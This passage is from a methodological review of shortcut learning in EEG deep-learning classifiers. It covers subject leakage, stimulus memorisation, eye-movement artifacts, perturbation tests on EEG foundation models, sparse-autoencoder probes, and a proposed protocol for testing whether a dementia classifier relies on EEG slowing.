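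| Del Pup and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or healthy | Nearly 100% | 58.1% (best design) | 33% |

The loss is smaller for seizures because every patient contributes segments with and without a seizure, so a model can't infer the label from the patient's identity. The last figure is close to the 59.7 percent that Ma and colleagues reached on new people. Readers should therefore be suspicious of a near-perfect score on the ADFTD recordings.

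Brookshire and colleagues also checked 63 published studies that used deep learning to identify disorders from EEG, and only 17 clearly kept each person's segments from appearing in both the training and test sets. A saliency map from one of the others may accurately show how a network recognises individual people. Collecting more segments from the same people does little to make the accuracy estimate more precise. Aggul had 17,056 segments in the Parkinson's data, but they came from 149 people, and the 95 percent interval for the best network's balanced accuracy ran from 55 to 72 percent.

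Test data can leak into training even when no person is in both the training and test sets. Many researchers stop training when the network does best on the test subjects, which Del Pup and colleagues also count as leakage. When they used a separate group to decide when to stop, EEGNet's median accuracy was the same or lower in 25 of 30 comparisons.

Studies that train and test on the same person must also take their training and test data from separate periods of time. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that trials recorded close together share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the background state of the brain. *CoupleFlow* (2026), a study on identifying which speaker a listener is attending to, includes a data set in which the EEG did not follow the sound at all. The paper therefore attributes any accuracy in that data set on windows from trials seen in training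 to the way the data were split.

The task can also supply a cue. In one set of imagined-speech recordings, *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) found that a classifier could distinguish word prompts from single speech sounds with 84 percent accuracy. A classifier could use this difference in any comparison where one class contains more words than the other. When the researchers kept only the seven speech sounds, an apparent effect of imagined speech fell from 2.9 points above chance to 0.2 points below it.

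### Recognising the picture or the film

A network can also do well by recognising the specific images people saw. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined recordings of ten people who saw 72 images from six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. Each person saw every image 72 times. At least 18 published papers had tested classifiers on responses to images that were also in the training data.

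Kilgallen and colleagues trained each classifier once, then tested it on familiar images and on new images from the same categories. For eight designs from the affected papers, accuracy was 4.5 to 7.9 points higher on familiar images. The design with the largest gap reached 51.3 percent on familiar images and 43.3 percent on new ones, where chance was 16.7 percent. So about 23 percent of its above-chance accuracy on familiar images came from recognizing those images, and the rest carried over to new ones.

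They then sorted the images into 12 meaningless groups, each with one image from every real category. Nothing about a new image can predict its group, and the same design scored 8.5 percent on new images, which is about chance. On familiar images it scored 19.5 percent. A researcher who saw only the 19.5 percent figure might conclude that the brain represents these groups. The saliency map would look plausible too, because recognising an image and recognising its category both draw on visual areas. This network also has a separate block that receives only occipital channels, which would favour a map over the visual cortex whatever the network had learned.

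The problem is more serious in emotion research, where every film clip in popular data sets has a fixed label, so a network can get the emotion right by recognising the clip. Testing on new people doesn't rule this out if they watched the same clips. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) tested three published methods on two data sets, FACED (123 people, 28 clips) and SEED (15 people, 15 clips). A linear classifier could identify the clip from the networks' internal activity with 6 to 15 times chance accuracy.

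They then tested on new people with clips that the final classifier had either seen or not seen in training. These are the balanced accuracies for positive against negative emotion on FACED:

| Method | Familiar clips | New clips | New clips after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The shuffled-label classifiers score higher because the published code keeps the training stage that does best on the test data, and a small test set makes a lucky stage more likely. Xu and Plataniotis also ran the shuffled version on familiar clips and subtracted the difference between its scores on familiar and new clips. After this correction, the drop in accuracy on new clips ranged from 2.2 to 44.4 percentage points across methods and tasks.

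The last column of the table shows that CLISA and DAEST do no better on new clips than classifiers trained on shuffled labels, so there is no sign that they detect emotion. MSHCL clearly does better. Xu and Plataniotis call the loss a lower bound on memorisation because the networks had seen all the clips during pretraining. But two sad films can affect the brain differently, so some of the loss may occur because the new clips are harder to classify.

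The emotion map in *EEG-PRIME* and the earlier work cited to support it also come from SEED, so both could simply show where the brain's responses to those 15 clips differ. The two methods that Xu and Plataniotis could test on SEED each lost about 12 points on new clips, but *EEG-PRIME* is a different network, and how much it would lose is unknown.

A scalp map can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut uses different electrodes from the expected signal.

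| Shortcut | Accuracy lost without it | Could a scalp map reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the person | 14 to 47 points in the studies by Brookshire and Aggul | Hardly ever, because the person's rhythms and signs of disease reach the same electrodes |
| Recognising a familiar image | 4 to 8 points in the affected designs | No, because both maps would show visual areas |
| Recognising a film clip | 2 to 44 points | Rarely, because an emotional film also engages vision and hearing |
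| Drift at one badly attached electrode | Not measured | Yes, if a single electrode stands out |
| Eye movements towards a cue | Not measured separately | Often, because the electrodes nearest the eyes stand out |

### A shortcut that the maps did expose

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues provide the best case for comparing maps with neurophysiology. After checking LRP on heartbeats, they trained LaBraM to tell left-hand from right-hand movements, real and imagined, in the PhysioNet recordings. A target on the left or right of a screen showed participants which hand to use. The researchers ran each of three training setups five times. Only two of the 15 runs exceeded 70 percent accuracy on new people, and most of the others performed close to chance.

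In the maps from the failed runs, relevance was concentrated near the eyes, at electrodes such as AF7, AF8 and Fp2. In the maps from the successful runs, it was on one side of the head near the temple. The share of relevance at FT7, an electrode in that area, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on new people.

Accuracy had already shown which runs failed. The maps suggested why, and they also gave a reason to doubt the successful runs, which accuracy could not have done. FT7 and its neighbours are closer to areas that control the face and eyes than to the hand areas around C3 and C4. The successful networks might therefore have used signals related to looking at the target rather than to moving the hand.

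The researchers tested this by training new networks, 20 for each set of electrodes.

| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy on new people |
|---|---|
| All 64 | 66.4% |
| Only ten at the sides of the head | 63.5% |
| All except those ten | 58.4% |

Ten electrodes at the temples worked almost as well as all 64, and removing them made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). This strongly supports the suspicion raised by the implausible saliency map. However, the test lacks a control that removes ten electrodes around C3 and C4, which would show whether the temples matter more than the expected sites.

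Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suggest that the successful networks used brain activity related to eye movements. The eyes' own electrical signals are at least as likely a source, since the ten electrodes are close to F7 and F8, where signals from sideways eye movements are strongest. Ma and colleagues found peaks at F7 and F8 in the same PhysioNet recordings and attributed them to movement planning, but eye movements towards the target now look like a better explanation.

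The explanation of the failed runs is less convincing. If people looked towards the target, their eye signals would have predicted the correct hand in new people too, so a network that used those signals should have done well. Accuracy near chance suggests that these networks memorised accidental features of large eye signals in the training data.

The LRP maps also passed a removal test on the best run. Replacing the channels that LRP ranked highest in each recording changed the output about 15 times as much as replacing random channels. Using a single ranking from the averaged map instead halved the effect, so the published average describes individual decisions less well than the maps for each recording do.

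The same study used maps to look for new hypotheses. People in virtual reality continuously rated how excited they felt, and LaBraM classified their excitement as high or low. The maps highlighted the electrode P6, which earlier work had linked to excitement, but also a group of central electrodes, including Cz and C2, over areas that prepare movement. The researchers propose that excitement may involve readiness to move.

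They considered a simpler explanation, that the network detected the thumb movements people used to give their ratings. The central group of electrodes was absent when the same networks predicted how pleasant the experience felt, although people gave those ratings with the same thumb. This is evidence against the thumb explanation but does not rule it out, because people may move the thumb differently when they rate excitement. The central group recurred across 15 runs, but all of them used recordings of the same eight test participants, and accuracy was only about 55 percent. Nobody has yet removed the central electrodes to see whether the networks needed them, or tested the idea on new recordings.

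### Changing the timing, the place or the rhythm

Researchers can test more directly whether a model depends on a particular signal by changing that signal in the recording. Wang, Yang and Coyle (*EEG-FM-Audit*, 2026) used three kinds of change to test four EEG foundation models (NeuroGPT, LaBraM, NeuroLM and EEGPT). They used two large clinical data sets, TUEV (six kinds of event) and TUAB (normal or abnormal recordings), and two smaller ones, one covering imagined left or right hand movement and the other four emotions (SEED-IV).

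The first change removes timing. A Fourier transform splits each channel $c$ into waves with an amplitude $|Y_c(f)|$ and a phase, the wave's position within its cycle. Wang and colleagues kept the amplitudes but replaced the phases with random ones, $\theta(f)$:

$$\hat x_c=\mathcal F^{-1}\big[\,|Y_c(f)|\,e^{i\theta(f)}\big]$$

Each channel keeps its power at every frequency, but a sharp spike spreads out over the whole segment. Performance fell for all four models. In the table, kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

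| Model | TUEV: change in F1 | Imagined movement: change in kappa | Kappa before the change (better of two settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroGPT | −0.163 | −0.290 | 0.290 |
| LaBraM | −0.078 | −0.072 | 0.088 |
| NeuroLM | −0.103 | −0.010 | 0.218 |
| EEGPT | −0.112 | −0.063 | 0.154 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that NeuroGPT and EEGPT generally depend more on timing than the other two models. The last column complicates this conclusion, because LaBraM's loss on imagined movement looks small but is about 80 percent of what the model had achieved, while NeuroLM lost only 5 percent.

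NeuroGPT's result is also hard to reconcile with reliance on the textbook signal, the weakening of motor rhythms. This weakening is a change in power, which the randomisation preserves. A network that relied on it should have kept most of its accuracy, as NeuroLM did, but NeuroGPT lost all of its accuracy. It may use some other feature of the EEG, or it may fail on such unnatural recordings.

The procedure removes all phase differences between channels as well as timing within them, because it gives every channel the same new phases. Two electrodes with opposite voltages, such as F7 and F8 during a sideways glance, would then rise and fall together. Adding the same random phase to each channel's own phase would scramble timing but preserve these differences, and comparing the two versions would show which loss affects the classifier.

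To test which scalp regions the models depended on, the researchers added random noise to one region at a time, with half the overall standard deviation of the signal. On TUEV, noise over frontal and temporal electrodes reduced performance the most. EEGPT's performance fell by up to 0.3 and NeuroLM's by less than 0.02. On SEED-IV, most models were most sensitive to noise over temporal electrodes. The imagined-movement data had only three central channels, so the researchers could not compare regions.

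Wang and colleagues then used TUEV to compare adding noise to the channels of a chosen region with adding it to the same number of random channels. LaBraM's balanced accuracy fell by 27.5 points with noise in frontal channels and by 9.6 with noise in random ones. NeuroGPT's fell by 1.8 points with noise in temporal channels and by 0.7 with noise in random ones. With four times as much noise, the regional and random drops were similar, at 25.3 and 22.7 points for LaBraM and 19.3 and 18.7 for NeuroGPT. Mild changes are therefore more informative, because heavy noise sharply lowers accuracy wherever it is added.

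The third change deletes a frequency band. All four models relied heavily on delta for TUEV, and several relied on alpha and beta for imagined movement, as expected from textbook neurophysiology. On SEED-IV, LaBraM and NeuroLM were most sensitive to delta, EEGPT to beta and alpha, and NeuroGPT to gamma. But balanced accuracy on SEED-IV was only 28 to 39 percent after tuning, and chance is 25 percent, so there was little above-chance performance to explain.

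The paper concludes that the models generally use established features of the EEG. Changing the EEG shows that the models depend on the altered signals, which a saliency map alone could not show. However, the match with physiology has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues link the frontal, temporal and delta results on TUEV to epilepsy, but eye movements are one of the six events in that data set, and a network has to use slow frontal signals to label them correctly. Results for each type of event would separate the two explanations. For emotion, some of the supporting studies also used SEED-IV, so its film clips could explain both the earlier findings and the new ones.

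### When removing alpha is simply a bigger change

The deleted bands were also unequal in size. Wang and colleagues compared slices 4 hertz wide and found that deleting 0.1 to 4 hertz cost LaBraM 13.7 points and NeuroGPT 8.8, while deleting 32 to 36 hertz had little effect. But EEG is much stronger at low frequencies. If power is proportional to $1/f$, the two slices contain power in the ratio

$$\frac{\ln(4/0.1)}{\ln(36/32)}\approx\frac{3.69}{0.118}\approx 31.$$

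Deleting the first slice therefore changes the recording far more, so a network might react to the size of the change rather than to the loss of delta activity.

*From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) measured how much this matters inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from many units, called latents, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one recognisable feature, such as the alpha rhythm.

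An earlier approach started from the feature instead. In *Concept-based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen and colleagues (2023) applied concept activation vectors to BENDR, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled EEG. The researcher collects examples of a concept and some unrelated recordings, and trains a linear classifier to separate the internal activity they produce. The classifier's weights define a direction $v$ inside the network. If $h$ is the internal activity for a recording and $z$ the logit of a class,

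$$S=v\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}$$

shows whether moving towards the concept raises that logit. Madsen and colleagues took their concepts from labelled EEG data sets and from brain anatomy.

This tests a concept in terms a neurologist can understand, but the direction may reflect anything else that distinguishes the examples. For instance, if the alpha examples come from people with closed eyes, the direction may partly represent the absence of blinks. It can also include parts that only cancel noise, the same objection that Haufe and colleagues raised against classifier weights.

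Sparse autoencoders don't require examples of a concept, but someone still has to work out what each latent means. A common method is to remove a feature from the input and see which latents respond. Cao and colleagues trained autoencoders on two EEG models, CBraMod and REVE, and on DINOv3, an image model that received the EEG as a picture. They used three data sets and three depths in each network, for a total of 27 combinations. They removed alpha (8 to 12 hertz) or a control band (30 to 34 hertz) and measured the average change in how often the latents activated.

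Removing alpha had 7.33 times the effect of removing the control band. But it also changed the recording more, so the researchers measured the size of each change from $x$ to $x'$ as

$$D=\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

and mixed the more heavily changed recording with the original until both changes had the same $D$. For one data set, this typically left only 12 percent of the alpha removal. The average ratio then fell to 1.42, with 19 of the 27 combinations above 1.

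Only a modest preference for alpha in the two EEG models remained. The ratio averaged 1.81 for REVE, 1.41 for CBraMod and 1.02 for the image model, and for REVE it was above 1 in all nine combinations. Even this preference depends on how one measures size. Dividing the original effects by the power removed, instead of matching $D$, gave an average ratio of 0.28, which would mean that the latents react less to alpha.

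Cao and colleagues also did not find a latent that they could simply call an alpha detector. In unaltered recordings, the latents most responsive to alpha had an average correlation of −0.07 with alpha power. Their average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for similarly active latents. The researchers therefore claim only that the latents are somewhat more sensitive to alpha than to one control band. They did not test whether any latent affects a diagnosis.

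### A protocol for one claim

The claim that a model detects Alzheimer's disease by slowed EEG rhythms requires evidence that slowing raises the model's score for the disease and that it explains much of the difference between patients and healthy people. The following protocol uses the 36 Alzheimer's patients and 29 healthy people in the ADFTD data.

The network must first work on people it was not trained on. In *Leakage-Safe Empirical Benchmarking of EEG-Based Machine Learning Pipelines for Dementia Classification* (Wang, Madarasingha and colleagues, 2026), the best method classified 57 of these 65 people correctly (87.7 percent) when each person was left out of training in turn. Researchers testing the claim should also leave each person they test out of training, and should use a separate group of people to decide when training stops.

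Researchers should publish their predictions before looking at any results. EEG slowing affects the whole head, so they have to narrow the claim before they can test location. A reasonable version is that the network uses stronger theta and weaker alpha at P3, Pz, P4, O1 and O2.

The next step is to slow the healthy people's rhythms by a realistic amount. For each frequency from 4 to 13 hertz, the researchers multiply the amplitude by

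$$g(f)=\sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{patients}}(f)}{P_{\text{healthy}}(f)}},$$

where $P$ is average power in the training data, and leave the phases and all other frequencies alone. If patients have 44 percent more theta power and 36 percent less alpha power, theta amplitude rises by 20 percent and alpha amplitude falls by 20 percent. The change has to come before any rescaling of the channels, and the outcome is the change in the gap between the logits for "Alzheimer's" and "healthy".

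If slowing has no consistent effect, the gap should rise in about half of the healthy people. A rise in 20 or more of the 29 would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, so 20 is a sensible threshold. This calculation assumes that people's results are independent, which is only approximately true when their networks share training data.

The reverse change, dividing by $g(f)$, gives patients the rhythms of healthy people and shows how much slowing matters to the network's output. Suppose the average gap is 1.5 for patients and −1.5 for healthy people, a difference of 3. If restoring the patients' rhythms lowers their average to 0.3, it removes 1.2 of the 3, or 40 percent. The network would then use slowing, but saying that it "detects the disease by slowed rhythms" would overstate the role of slowing. The researchers could require the change to remove at least half of the difference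 before they make that claim.

Both results need controls of the same size. If theta and alpha contain half of a signal's power, changing their amplitudes by 20 percent gives $D=0.2^2\times0.5=0.02$. Changing the amplitude of a beta band with a tenth of the power by 45 percent gives the same $D$. The researchers should test both increases and decreases in amplitude, in more than one band. They should also slow the rhythms at five control electrodes, such as Fp1, Fp2, F7, Fz and F8, again matching $D$.

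| Test | Prediction | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Slow healthy people's rhythms | Gap rises in at least 20 of 29 people | Gap rises in fewer |
| Restore patients' rhythms | At least half of the group difference disappears | Most of the difference remains |
| Make an equal change in beta | Smaller effect | Similar or larger effect |
| Make the same change at the front | Smaller effect | Similar or larger effect |
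| Repeat everything at a new hospital | Same pattern, with accuracy well above chance | Pattern or accuracy disappears |

For the last test, the researchers train a final network on all the ADFTD recordings, then keep the network, the cut-off for a diagnosis and the function $g(f)$ fixed. The clinic recordings that Brookshire and colleagues used would suit this test, since they have the same 19 electrode positions and include five minutes with eyes closed. The patients in that study were on average ten years older than the comparison group, so the researchers would have to select people of similar age. They should report both the network's accuracy and how well it ranks patients above others, because different equipment can shift all the scores.

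If the network relies on slowing, it should also give healthy people higher scores for the disease when they are sleepy, because drowsiness slows the EEG too. If their scores stay the same, the network must be using something that distinguishes the disease from drowsiness, and the claim that it relies on slowing is at best incomplete.
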